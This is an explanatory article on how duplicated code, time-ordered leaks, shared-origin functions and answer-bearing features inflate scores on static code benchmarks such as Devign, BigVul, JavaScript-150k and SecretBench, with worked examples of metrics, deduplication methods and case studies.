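# Data leakage and validity in benchmarks built from static code fragments, and what executable tests change

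## What is a static code benchmark, and what should its score show?

A static code benchmark is a set of source-code fragments with stored answers, which researchers use to measure how well a machine-learning model performs a programming task. Each fragment is usually one function or file taken out of its program. The model produces an answer for each fragment, and a script compares it with the stored answer without building or running the code. The model's score is the share of answers that match, or a related figure.

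Researchers have made such benchmarks for finding security flaws, recognising equivalent code, completing unfinished code and describing code in English. The format is still in use. For example, *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) uses a static dataset of C and C++ functions to compare vulnerability detectors that look up related material before classifying a function. Static benchmarks are easy to run and can hold hundreds of thousands of items, since no one has to get each program working first. But a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with the ability the benchmark is named for.

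### One function's path through a benchmark

Suppose a function in an open-source C project copies incoming data into a buffer without checking the length, so an attacker could overwrite memory. A developer notices the problem, adds a check and saves the change as a commit, a recorded set of edits. A public security tracker links to that commit.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) built *DiverseVul* in a typical way. They crawled security trackers, followed the links to the commits that fixed vulnerabilities, and extracted the functions in the affected files. If a commit changed a function, they labeled the old version "vulnerable" and the new version "not vulnerable". They also labeled the unchanged functions in the same files "not vulnerable". Under this rule, the buffer function is labeled "vulnerable" because a security fix changed it, and it enters the dataset without its callers or the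 rest of the program.

A random split then assigns 80% of the functions to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing, and this one goes into the test set. After training, the model receives the function's text and outputs "vulnerable". This matches the stored label, so the script counts the answer as correct. It would do so whether the model relied on the missing check, a variable name common in buggy projects, or the function's length.

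The score therefore measures agreement with a label, which records whether a security fix changed the function. Reading the score as skill at finding vulnerabilities assumes that the label correctly identifies vulnerable functions and that the model matches it by recognizing the vulnerability.

### The main tasks and datasets

Most research on vulnerability detection uses this set-up. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading software-engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that 88% pose the task as a yes-or-no question about a single function.

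Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul recur in the literature on this task. For *Devign*, Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019) collected commits from four C projects, and four security researchers spent about 600 hours deciding which of them fixed vulnerabilities. The researchers labelled whole commits, and each changed function took its commit's label. The public part holds 27,318 functions from QEMU and FFmpeg and is also included in *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 14 datasets covering ten tasks. BigVul is larger and uses automatic labels, drawn from commits that public vulnerability records link to. Chen and colleagues count 264,919 functions in it, 11,823 of them labelled vulnerable. Their own dataset, DiverseVul, has 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions from 797 projects.

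Clone detection compares pairs of code fragments. The two fragments in a clone pair may be identical apart from layout and comments, differ also in their names, differ by a few statements, or look nothing alike but do the same job. The usual Java dataset is BigCloneBench. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) reconstructs how it was built. Human judges decided whether individual methods (Java's term for functions) performed one of 43 common jobs, such as copying a file. Software then paired the methods that shared a job, which gave more than eight million pairs labelled as true clones.

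In code completion, a model reads code up to some point and predicts what follows. JavaScript-150k, from the SRI group at ETH Zurich, contains 150,000 GitHub files, with 100,000 for training and 50,000 for evaluation. *code2seq* (2018) introduced Java-Large, which has about 16 million examples from 9,500 popular Java projects. For each example, the model reads a method's body and predicts the method's name word by word. For a method called setMaxConnectionsPerServer, the stored answer is "set max connections per server".

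In code summarisation, the model writes an English comment instead of a name. CodeXGLUE's version has more than 900,000 training examples in six programming languages. Benchmarks for this kind of task often use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the model's comment shares with a human-written one.

### Splits, and why a held-out score can predict anything

A split divides a dataset into training, validation and test parts. The model learns from the training part. Its developers use the validation part to choose between variants, such as different settings or stopping points, and should use the test part only once, for a final measurement. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) explain in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* that the test part is needed because people, as well as algorithms, overfit, which means learning patterns that hold in the data at hand but not beyond it.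 A developer who tries fifty variants and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck on those items.

Let f(x) be 1 if the model answers item x correctly and 0 if it does not. The test score over n items is then

score = (1/n) × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)].

This average is a fair estimate of how often the model will be right in use if two conditions hold. The test items must resemble independent draws from the code the model will be used on, and nothing about them may have influenced the model. The score then differs from the true rate only by chance, and that difference is usually small when there are thousands of items. CodeXGLUE's test set for Devign has about 2,700 functions, so for a model that is right 60% of the time, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2,700), or roughly 0.9 percentage points. If either condition fails, the error is systematic, and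 adding more items of the same sort would not remove it.

The code a tool will be used on depends on the tool. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, gives the example of a completion tool that predicts the next token, meaning the next word or symbol. Developers paste copied code instead of typing it, so the tool will rarely have to predict it, and a fair test should leave it out. A tool that makes scrambled code readable again will constantly process the same copied libraries, so its test should include the duplicates. Allamanis notes that researchers seldom measure a model by watching engineers use it, and instead split whatever dataset is available into training and test sets.

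How a benchmark divides its data into training and test sets affects what its score estimates. Lu and colleagues found no official split for Devign, so they shuffled the functions, and functions from the same file can appear in both sets. *code2seq* keeps every Java-Large project whole and tests on projects absent from training. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, sort their functions by commit date and test on the most recent tenth. A random split of functions estimates performance on more code from projects in the training data, which is the easier case. A split by project or by date comes closer to the situation of a team that installs a detector and runs it on code written later.

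The items can also depend on one another. CodeXGLUE's version of BigCloneBench has about 1.73 million pairs, made from only 9,134 methods. Each method appears in about 380 pairs on average, so the effective number of independent observations is far below 1.73 million.

### Leakage and contamination

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information about test items during training that it would not have in real use. The simplest case is a test item that also appears in the training set. Yang and colleagues demonstrated a subtler case. They generated 200 rows of noise, each with 10,000 random features and a random yes-or-no label. No model can do better than about 50% on such data. They then used all 200 rows to pick the 25 features that best matched the labels, before splitting the rows into training and test sets. The model reached 76% accuracy on the test rows because, although none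 of those rows were in the training set, their labels had helped determine which features the model used.

Mistakes like this are common. Yang and colleagues ran an automatic checker over more than 100,000 public data-science notebooks, and it flagged leakage in nearly 30% of them. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected reports of such errors from 17 research fields, affecting 329 papers. Leakage can also arise in ways specific to source code, because programmers copy files between projects and a repaired function is nearly identical to the broken one it replaced.

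Contamination is a form of leakage that comes from a model's general training. A large language model is first trained on an enormous body of text and code, much of it from the public internet. If that body includes a benchmark's items or their solutions, the benchmark is contaminated for that model, even if the benchmark's own split is flawless. Benchmark builders can find ordinary leakage by comparing their training and test files, and can fix it by dividing the data again. Neither step helps with contamination, because the leaked material is in a corpus that the builders did not assemble and often cannot inspect. Contamination also varies by model, since the same test function can be new to a model whose training data ends before its publication and familiar to one trained a year later. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) add in *Measuring what Matters* that new benchmarks built from old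 ones are at higher risk, because reused items have had longer to spread.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

A yes-or-no detector can be right or wrong in two ways each. It can flag a vulnerable function (a true positive) or miss it (a false negative), and it can clear a safe function (a true negative) or flag it by mistake (a false positive). The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct.
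- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

The table applies them to an invented test set of 1,000 functions, 45 of which (4.5%) are vulnerable, the same proportion as in BigVul.

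| | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working detector | 27 | 18 | 33 | 922 | 94.9% | 45% | 60% | 51% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 45 | 0 | 955 | 95.5% | undefined | 0% | 0% |

A program that labels every function "safe" without reading any code scores 95.5% accuracy, higher than the working detector, which finds 27 of the 45 vulnerable functions.

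The same thing happens with real models. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on a merged dataset in which about 7.9% of functions are labeled "vulnerable", so always answering "safe" would give about 92.1% accuracy. RoBERTa, a language model they trained on a small dataset, reached 91.7% accuracy but found fewer than 5% of the vulnerable functions. Their best model, NatGen, trained on far more data, found 43% of them, but its accuracy was 92.3%, only about 0.6 points higher than RoBERTa's.

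Most papers report F1 because it exposes a model that gives every function the same answer. Ding and colleagues object that F1 combines misses and false alarms into a single penalty, whereas almost all code in practice is safe, so false alarms quickly accumulate. NatGen wrongly flagged about 3.5% of safe functions. In a project with 20,000 functions, someone would have to read through roughly 700 false alarms.

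Scores for generated text raise other difficulties. Exact matching gives no credit for a correct line of code that differs from the stored one. BLEU gives partial credit for shared wording, but the score can depend heavily on how it is computed. *code2seq* reports that an earlier system for writing code comments had a published BLEU score of 38.17, but when the *code2seq* team recomputed the score from that system's saved predictions, they got 8.97.

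### What has to hold before a score means anything

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts such traits with height, which can be measured with a ruler. The ability to find vulnerabilities is more like personality, because researchers have to infer it from performance on chosen tasks. One check on the inference is whether different benchmarks for the same ability agree. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

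For a static code benchmark, the doubts come down to three questions:

1. Was the test independent of training? If test items or close relatives of them reached the model beforehand, the score partly measures memory.
2. Are the stored answers right, and can anyone work them out from the fragment? A security fix may also change harmless code, which then carries a false "vulnerable" label, and some functions are dangerous only because of how the rest of the program calls them.
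3. Does the metric reward the skill that people want? Accuracy on rare vulnerabilities mostly rewards saying "safe".

A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. A benchmark with no duplicates can still have wrong labels, and one with perfect labels can still use a metric that a model can satisfy by always giving the same answer. Leakage usually raises a score, while wrong labels can lower it by marking correct answers as mistakes, or raise it if the model learns the same errors from its training data. A single percentage does not show which of these has happened, so each question needs its own check.

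An executable benchmark builds and runs code, usually against a set of tests, and grades the model on what the program does instead of comparing the model's answer with a stored one. Two different solutions can therefore both count as correct, but the grades are only as reliable as the tests.

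## How does copied code inflate a score?

Copied code inflates a score when one copy of a file is in the training set and another is in the test set. The model can then answer the test item from memory and be marked correct. This happens often with source code, even when researchers split their data carefully, because public repositories contain far more copies than most people expect.

### Why public code is full of copies

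*DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017) mapped copied files across 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are copies of whole projects that GitHub itself records as copies. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, a thesis that reprints the study, reports that the projects held 428 million files in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, of which only 85 million were distinct. Copies made up 40% of the Java files, 71% of the Python files, 73% of the C++ files and 94% of the JavaScript files.

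Most of this copying is ordinary programming practice. Developers often put a library's source code inside their own project. JavaScript's package manager, npm, downloads libraries into a folder called node_modules. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects had saved that folder to GitHub, but those folders accounted for almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Even without them, 89% of the JavaScript files were copies. Code generators also add copies, because a tool that sets up new web projects writes nearly the same starting files each time.

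Choosing popular projects reduces the problem but does not remove it. Among the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars in each language, copies made up 9% of Java files, 28% of Python files, 41% of C and C++ files and 44% of JavaScript files.

A file also resembles its own earlier versions. Some newer training sets for language models include every past version of every file, so Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, measured this resemblance in a random sample of 306 repositories. In a typical repository, all the versions together are about 19 times the size of the current code, since most edits change only a few lines. Removing exact copies doesn't reduce this total, because no two versions are identical. Keeping one file from each group of similar files cuts it to about twice the size of the current code.

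### How copies change an average

The effect of duplicated code depends on which set each copy is in, and Allamanis separates three cases. If both copies are in the training set ("in-train" duplicates), the model gives that code extra weight. If both are in the test set ("in-test" duplicates), one success or failure counts twice, which can move the score either way. If one copy is in each set ("cross-set" duplicates), the model has already seen the test item, so the score usually rises.

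Suppose a set has N files, of which U are distinct, and file xᵢ appears cᵢ times. The ordinary average counts each distinct file cᵢ times:

score = (1/N) × [c₁f(x₁) + c₂f(x₂) + … + c_U f(x_U)].

Allamanis splits each cᵢ into one original and cᵢ − 1 surplus copies. If d = (N − U)/N is the share of surplus copies, then

score = (1 − d) × unbiased score + d × duplication bias.

The unbiased score is the average over the distinct files, and the duplication bias is the average over the surplus copies. For example, take 100 files, of which 20 are surplus copies, so d = 0.2. If the model scores 0.45 on the distinct files and 0.85 on the surplus copies, the reported score is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.53, which is 0.08 higher than the unbiased score.

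As it stands, this formula corrects only for repeats within one set. If a test file's only copy is in the training set, the file doesn't count toward d, even though the model was trained on that copy. The same formula can measure leakage if d is instead the share of test items that have a copy in the training set, and the two averages are the model's scores on new items and on copied items. The inflation is then d × (score on copied items − score on new items), so it is large only when copies are common and the model does much better on them.

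### How to find near-duplicates

The simplest way to find copies is to compute a hash of each file, a short fingerprint based on its exact bytes. Identical files have the same hash, but adding a single space produces a different one. These two Java functions do the same thing with the same names, and their hashes differ:

```java
int countOpen(List<Order> orders) {
    int total = 0;
    for (Order o : orders) {
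        if (o.isOpen()) total++;
    }
    return total;
}
```

```java
// Counts the orders that are still open.
int countOpen(List<Order> orders)
{
  int total = 0;
  for (Order o : orders)
    if (o.isOpen()) total++;
  return total;
}
```

A benchmark builder who removes only exact copies would keep two fragments that differ only in spacing, braces and a comment. If a random split put one in the training set and the other in the test set, the test item would be new only in those details.

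Allamanis adapted an existing clone detector, SourcererCC, to catch such pairs:

1. Split each file into tokens and keep only the identifiers (names) and literals (fixed values such as numbers and strings).
2. Record these tokens as a set, which lists each one once, and as a multiset, which also counts how often each one appears.
3. Compare two files by Jaccard similarity, the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union.
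4. Treat the files as duplicates if the similarity is above 0.8 for the sets and above 0.7 for the multisets.
5. Join matching pairs into clusters and keep one file from each cluster.

Both functions above contain the same eight distinct tokens (countOpen, List, Order, orders, total, 0, o and isOpen), with 13 occurrences in all. Both similarities are therefore 1, and the method would match the two functions.

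A renamed variable is harder to detect in short code. If the second function used "count" instead of "total", the two sets would share seven tokens out of nine, a similarity of 0.78. The multisets would share 10 occurrences out of 16, or 0.63. Both figures are below the thresholds, so one new name would hide the copy. In a file with 60 distinct tokens, the same change would leave a set similarity of 59/61, or 0.97. Allamanis avoids the problem by leaving out files with fewer than 20 identifier tokens, which would exclude this example.

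Clustering also simplifies the matches: if file A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C are not similar enough to match directly. Allamanis checked 200 matched pairs by hand and found that all were real duplicates, which shows that the method rarely joins unrelated files. The check did not measure how many copies the method misses, so the duplication rates are probably underestimates.

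Comparing every pair of files is also slow. The 112,000 files that Allamanis could process from JavaScript-150k form about 6.3 billion pairs, and comparing them took five hours on a 16-core machine. Larger projects, such as *MLE-World* (2026), use an approximation called MinHash. *MLE-World* trains a model to predict the results of machine-learning experiments, and its data consist of programs written by AI agents, which often resubmit nearly the same code. Its procedure first replaces every name with a placeholder, so renaming a variable no longer hides a copy. It then gives each program a signature of 128 numbers, designed so that the chance of two programs agreeing on any one number equals their Jaccard similarity.

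The numbers are split into 16 groups of eight, and two programs become candidates for a match if all eight numbers in at least one group match. Two programs with similarity s have a 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶ chance of becoming candidates. That chance is 99.99% at a similarity of 0.9, the threshold that *MLE-World* uses, but only 61% at 0.7, so the settings suit close copies but would miss many looser ones.

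A check for duplicates should compare the model's inputs, which may differ from the files on disk. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, studied detectors that turn a program's bytes into a grayscale picture and classify the picture. The builders of one benchmark, MalNet-Tiny, had removed repeated Android apps by file hash, but 14.9% of the test pictures were still identical, pixel for pixel, to a training picture. Two app files can contain the same code but differ elsewhere, such as in a signing certificate, and the picture shows only the code. When Larson and Leach removed duplicates by comparing the pictures and retrained the classifier, its accuracy fell by 8.4 percentage points.

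### How much Allamanis found

Allamanis applied the detector to ten public datasets. Their builders had all taken steps to remove exact copies, but every dataset still contained near-duplicates. The surplus copies ranged from 4.7% of files in Java-Small to 68.7% in Concode, a collection of single Java methods.

The way researchers split a dataset determines how many of these copies cause leakage. In Java-Large, surplus copies make up 20.2% of files. If researchers split the files at random, 60% for training and 40% for testing, about 24.1% of the test files will have a duplicate in the training set. Under the official split, which keeps each project whole, the figure is 8.9%. Splitting by project keeps near-identical files from the same project together, but a library that developers have copied into many projects can still end up in both the training and test sets.

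To measure the effect on scores, Allamanis trained a small neural network to predict the next token in JavaScript-150k, leaving the copies in the training data as most earlier research had done. Allamanis then scored the network on test files with and without the cross-set duplicates, and did the same for several published models. The last column of the table gives the score after retraining on data without copies.

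| Task and measure | Test with copies | Test without copies | Trained and tested without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, small network, accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% | 49.2% |
| Next token, identifiers only, accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| String literals, PHOG, accuracy | 43.9% | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Variable names, JsNice, accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | 29.4% |
| Method names, code2vec, F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% | 46.0% |

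The network's overall accuracy fell by six points, but its accuracy on identifiers fell by half. Much of any program consists of brackets, semicolons and keywords, which a model can predict from the rules of the language whether or not it has seen the file. Having seen the file helps most with names and strings, because they are much rarer and harder to guess. Programmers would also want the most help with these tokens.

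The share of copied files can understate the share of copied answers. About 24.1% of the test files in JavaScript-150k should have a duplicate in training. If those files held the same share of the variables, and JsNice named every one of them correctly, its accuracy would rise from 34.4% to only 50.2%. Its actual accuracy was 55.0%, so the copied files probably contain more variables than average, perhaps because many of them are large libraries. In estimates of inflation, d should therefore be the share of graded answers that come from copied code.

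A smaller training set after deduplication cannot explain the difference between the first two columns of the table, because both come from the same trained model. The last column suggests that the models learned little from the extra copies. Retraining without copies barely changed the small network's accuracy and slightly improved code2vec's. JsNice got worse, perhaps because its default settings suited a larger training set. Larson and Leach tested whether extra copies help by adding more copies of existing pictures to a training set, and accuracy did not improve.

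Copied code may also be easier in itself, which is harder to rule out. Programmers often copy routine code, and a model might do well on it without having seen that exact file. If so, the gap between the two test scores reflects a difference in difficulty as well as memorization. The score on code without copies is still the better estimate of how a tool will perform on new code.

### Why copies can change a ranking

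Copies make a benchmark less reliable for comparing models because they raise some models' scores more than others, depending on how much each model memorizes. When Allamanis enlarged the small network by lengthening the vectors that represent each token, the gap between its scores with and without copies grew. A larger network has more room to store particular files as well as general patterns.

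Suppose a small model answers 50% of new items and 60% of copied items correctly, while a large one answers 48% and 90%. If 24% of the test items are copies, the small model scores 0.76 × 50% + 0.24 × 60% = 52.4%, and the large one scores 58.1%. The large model appears almost six points better, although it is worse on new code.

Liu, Caragea and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, found such a reversal when they compared a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, with a neural network that reads a graph of each app's possible execution paths. Although all the test apps were newer than the training apps, in many test periods more than half of the test apps were identical or nearly identical to a training app in the form that at least one of the models received. The random forest scored higher on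 the full test data, but after the researchers removed the matching apps, the neural network scored higher in seven of eight test periods.

Removing copies does not always change the ranking. The same researchers re-examined a published malware detector that its developers update each month with newly labeled apps. The detector still had the best overall scores after they removed the matching apps, but in some tests its lead nearly disappeared. On one dataset, with 50 newly labeled apps a month, its F1 lead over the best earlier method shrank from 15.9 points to 2.6.

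The random forest, the simpler of the two models, lost its lead in the reversal. Allamanis tested the effect of size within one kind of network, so the result does not imply that a large neural network always benefits more from copies than a simpler method does.

### SecretBench, a recent case

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2018, but it persists in current benchmarks. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, examined SecretBench, a widely used dataset for finding passwords, keys and other secrets that programmers have left in source code. It has 97,479 possible secrets, some real and some false alarms. For each one, Soltaniani and Ghafari took the 200 characters before and after it, leaving out the possible secret. They looked for exact copies of these passages and used Allamanis's method and thresholds to find near-duplicates.

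Of the passages, 22.0% were unique, 8.7% were near-duplicates, and 69.3% were exact copies of at least one other passage. The 67,523 exact copies contained 6,837 different texts, so each text appeared about ten times on average. With a random split, most of these texts would be almost certain to appear in both the training and test sets.

The researchers then trained four models on a subset of 23,352 passages from seven programming languages and tested them in three ways. The "mixed" test included all the copies. The "near-duplicate" test kept one passage from each group of exact copies, along with the near-duplicates. For the "unique" test, they trained on data that included copies but tested only on passages with no exact or near match. The table gives each model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.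 It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for random guessing.

| Model | Mixed | Near-duplicate | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, only a new final classifier trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest lost the most, finding 86% of the real secrets in the mixed test but only 56% in the unique test. GraphCodeBERT, a language model pretrained on 2.3 million functions, lost the least when the researchers retrained all of it. Pretraining alone does not explain this advantage, because the same pretrained model lost twice as much when they trained only a new final classifier.

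This experiment isolates the effect of copies less cleanly than Allamanis's did. The models in the three tests had different training data, and the near-duplicate test used fewer than half as many passages, so some of the drop could have other causes. But the scores of all four models fell at each step, and the gap between the best and worst models grew from 0.08 to 0.25. The mixed scores made the choice of detector seem to matter much less than it does.

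### The nearest-neighbor baseline

An easy way to look for this problem is to test a nearest-neighbor program, which finds the training item most similar to the test item and copies that item's answer. Allamanis recommends including such a program in every comparison. If it does surprisingly well against the trained models, the test set may contain many duplicates of the training data.

*Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2018) examines an existing neural network that writes commit messages, the short notes developers attach to their changes. The network reads a diff, which lists the lines a developer added and removed. Its creators had trained it on about 26,000 commits from popular Java projects, and it scored 31.92 BLEU on 3,000 others.

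To find out why the network did so well, Liu, Xia and colleagues rated 200 of its messages and judged 71 of them good. For 70 of those 71, they found a nearly identical message in the training set, attached to a similar diff. In one case, a developer had added a library called h2o_hosts to a file. The network wrote "Add h2o_hosts", and the training set contained "add h2o_hosts" for almost the same edit to another file.

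The researchers then built a program that copies messages by design. It counts the words in a new diff and finds the five training diffs with the most similar counts. It then picks the one that shares the most word sequences with the new diff and returns that commit's message unchanged. The program scored 38.55, almost seven points more than the neural network. It took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor, while training the network had taken 38 hours on a graphics card.

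Part of both scores came from messages that can be written without a neural network. About 16% of the dataset consisted of automatic messages from a software bot or stock phrases such as "update changelog". Without them, the copying program still outscored the retrained network, 16.42 to 14.19, but both scores had fallen by more than half. Six doctoral students then rated messages from the cleaned data on a scale from 0 to 4, without knowing which method had produced them. Neither method did well, with the copying program averaging 1.46 and the network 1.34.

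The copying program cannot describe a change unlike any it has stored, so its score shows what score retrieval alone can reach on this benchmark. Because copying scored higher than the network, the network's BLEU score of 31.92 was not evidence that it had learned to summarize changes.

A high nearest-neighbor score is a reason to inspect the data, but it does not prove that the split is faulty, because some development work is repetitive. When Liu, Xia and colleagues reshuffled the commits and divided them ten different ways, most test diffs still closely resembled a training diff. Developers often add missing imports and change version numbers, and a tool that reuses an old commit message for such a change may be doing what they want.

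### When copies belong in the test

JsNice is a real example of the tool mentioned earlier, which makes scrambled code readable and should therefore be tested on data that includes copies. It suggests variable names for JavaScript in which a program has replaced the original names with short, meaningless ones. Its developers told Allamanis that the code people submit to their public service often includes parts of common libraries, in many different versions. Both the training data and the test data for JsNice should therefore include all those versions.

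Allamanis agrees, and presents the drop from 55.0% to 34.4% as a result for new code only. The lower figure is more relevant to someone restoring names in their company's unpublished program. Someone examining ordinary websites could reasonably expect a higher one, because those sites reuse the same libraries.

Malware detection is a less clear case, because real detectors also see the same apps repeatedly. Liu, Caragea and colleagues still argue that a model should be judged on the apps that do not match its training data. Security analysts already have faster ways to recognize known malware, such as comparing an app with a stored signature. They need a learned model mainly for the remaining apps, so its score on those is a better measure of what it adds. This argument depends on analysts having those other tools. If the model works alone, its performance on familiar apps matters too.

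Researchers can also keep duplicates and reduce their weight. Allamanis suggests weighting each file by 1/cᵢ, where cᵢ is the number of copies in its cluster, so that ten copies together count as much as one unduplicated file. A model can still learn from small differences between versions without treating a popular library as ten separate examples. The weighting corrects the averages within the training set and within the test set, but it does not stop leakage between them, because a model can still be tested on files whose copies it trained on.

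Reporting separate scores for new and copied items is the most informative option, because users can then combine them to match their own work. In the earlier example, the model scored 0.45 on new code and 0.85 on copies. A team that uses it only on new code should expect 0.45. If 60% of a team's code comes from familiar libraries, it should expect 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.69. The benchmark's combined score of 0.53 is wrong for both teams, because it is based on 20% copied code, a proportion that resulted from how the dataset happened to be collected.

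## What else can leak when the copies are gone?

Removing duplicates stops a benchmark from testing a model on code it has already seen. But a training set can reveal a test answer without containing a copy of the test item. It may include a later version of the same function, or another function that the same developer repaired in the same way on the same day. And if a benchmark describes each item with measurements, its builders may have calculated one of those measurements from the answer.

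### Time travel

Time travel means training on code written later than the code in the test set. In the earlier example, the dataset contains both the function with the missing length check and its repaired version. Ding and colleagues point out that a random split can put the repaired version in training and the older one in the test set. A filter for exact copies doesn't prevent this, because the two versions differ. A detector used in practice when the older version was current could not have learned from the repair, because no one had written it yet.

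This leak can raise or lower a score. A model that has learned that this function normally checks the length may detect that the check is missing, but if it has mostly memorized text, it may wrongly repeat the "not vulnerable" label of a nearly identical function.

Sorting the code by date and testing on the newest part removes most of the problem, but labels can still leak later information. In *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of models that predict which commits contain bugs. Suppose developers discover in 2021 that a commit from 2018 was faulty. A model meant to represent what was possible in 2019 should be trained with that commit labeled "not buggy", because no one knew about the fault at the time. Today's label would include information that only became available two years later.

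### Functions with a shared origin

Developers often fix the same mistake in several places at once. In one commit to QEMU, a hardware emulator, they changed the check `offset > 0x200` to `offset >= 0x200` in six functions. A random split could put five of those functions in the training set and the sixth in the test set. The functions may differ enough to pass a duplicate filter, but the model would still have trained on five examples of the mistake it has to find.

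*Toward Improved Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detection* (Sejfia, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes this case, then focuses on single vulnerabilities that span several functions. One flaw in the Linux kernel, for example, involved functions that carry out jumps and returns, and others that set the address of the next instruction. Such vulnerabilities made up 22% of those the researchers could trace in the data for a detector called ReVeal, and 37% of those in BigVul, which another detector, LineVul, uses. They accounted for 55% of the vulnerable functions in the ReVeal data and 75% in BigVul.

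Across 30 random ReVeal splits, about 95% of these vulnerabilities had functions in both the training and test sets. In LineVul's fixed split, 36% had functions in all three of the training, validation and test sets. Sejfia and colleagues recommend keeping all the functions of a vulnerability in the same set. The parts of a vulnerability become public together, so a real detector would never train on the labels of some parts before having to find the others.

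When they retrained ReVeal this way, its recall on individual functions fell from 91% to 87%. The share of multi-function vulnerabilities in which it flagged every function fell from 77% to 66%. Single runs varied by 8 or 9 points on this second measure, but both figures are averages over 30 runs. LineVul's results are harder to interpret because the new procedure also increased the proportion of vulnerable functions in its training data, which alone would make a detector flag more code. Its precision dropped from 99% to 54%, while its recall rose from 87% to 91%.

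Functions from different commits can still come from the same project and share its naming habits, helper functions and typical mistakes. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) describes a detector trained on FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and tested on QEMU. Its PR-AUC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, was about 0.43, compared with 0.64 on a random split. Part of that drop may come from a difference in the share of vulnerable functions, which also affects PR-AUC.

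The same experiment tested whether names were responsible. Renaming the identifiers in the test code lowered the scores on the random split but slightly raised them on QEMU, as expected if the detector had learned FFmpeg's names. However, the version of the detector that gained the most on QEMU used only numerical code metrics. Renaming must therefore have changed something besides the words, so this is weak evidence about names.

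### A feature that contains the answer

FindBugs searches Java programs for known bug patterns. Many of its warnings are false alarms or concern problems that developers choose not to fix, so researchers have trained models to pick out the "actionable" ones. One group reduced 116 proposed measurements to 23 "Golden Features", including the age of the file, its ratio of comments to code, and how many other warnings in it were actionable. Later studies using these features reported up to 98% precision and 96% recall.

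In *Detecting False Alarms from Automatic Static Analysis Tools*, Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) investigated why the features worked so well, starting with the labels. The earlier researchers had run FindBugs on one version of a project and on another from two years later. They labeled a warning actionable if it had disappeared and its file still existed, and a false alarm if it was still there.

The same labels went into some of the features. The "warning context" of a file was

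(actionable warnings − false alarms) / all warnings in the file.

The count included the warning that the model had to classify. If a file has only one warning, this feature is (1 − 0)/1 = 1 when the warning is actionable and (0 − 1)/1 = −1 when it is a false alarm, so its value gives away the label. In a file with many warnings, each one affects the feature less, but warnings in the same file tend to have the same label, so the model can still learn a lot from the feature about what happened over the next two years. Five of the 23 features had this flaw.

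The data also contained duplicates, because warnings that persisted from a project's training version to its test version appeared in both sets. Kang and colleagues corrected the two problems separately and then together. The table shows averages across the projects. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random actionable warning above a random false alarm, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Correction | F1 | AUC |
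|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Five leaking features removed | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Both removed | 0.31 | 0.59 |

Removing only the duplicates did not lower the score, so a researcher who checked for nothing else would have concluded that the result was sound. But a model that used only the five leaking features scored 0.83.

Some of the lost performance might have been legitimate, since a file's past warnings could help predict new ones. Kang and colleagues therefore recalculated the five features using only information available at the time. F1 rose to 0.38, but a program that called every warning actionable scored 0.43 on the same data.

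The two-year interval was arbitrary. In Derby, a Java database, 10% of the test warnings counted as actionable after two years and 66% after four. The model's F1 on these same warnings rose from 0.06 to 0.72.

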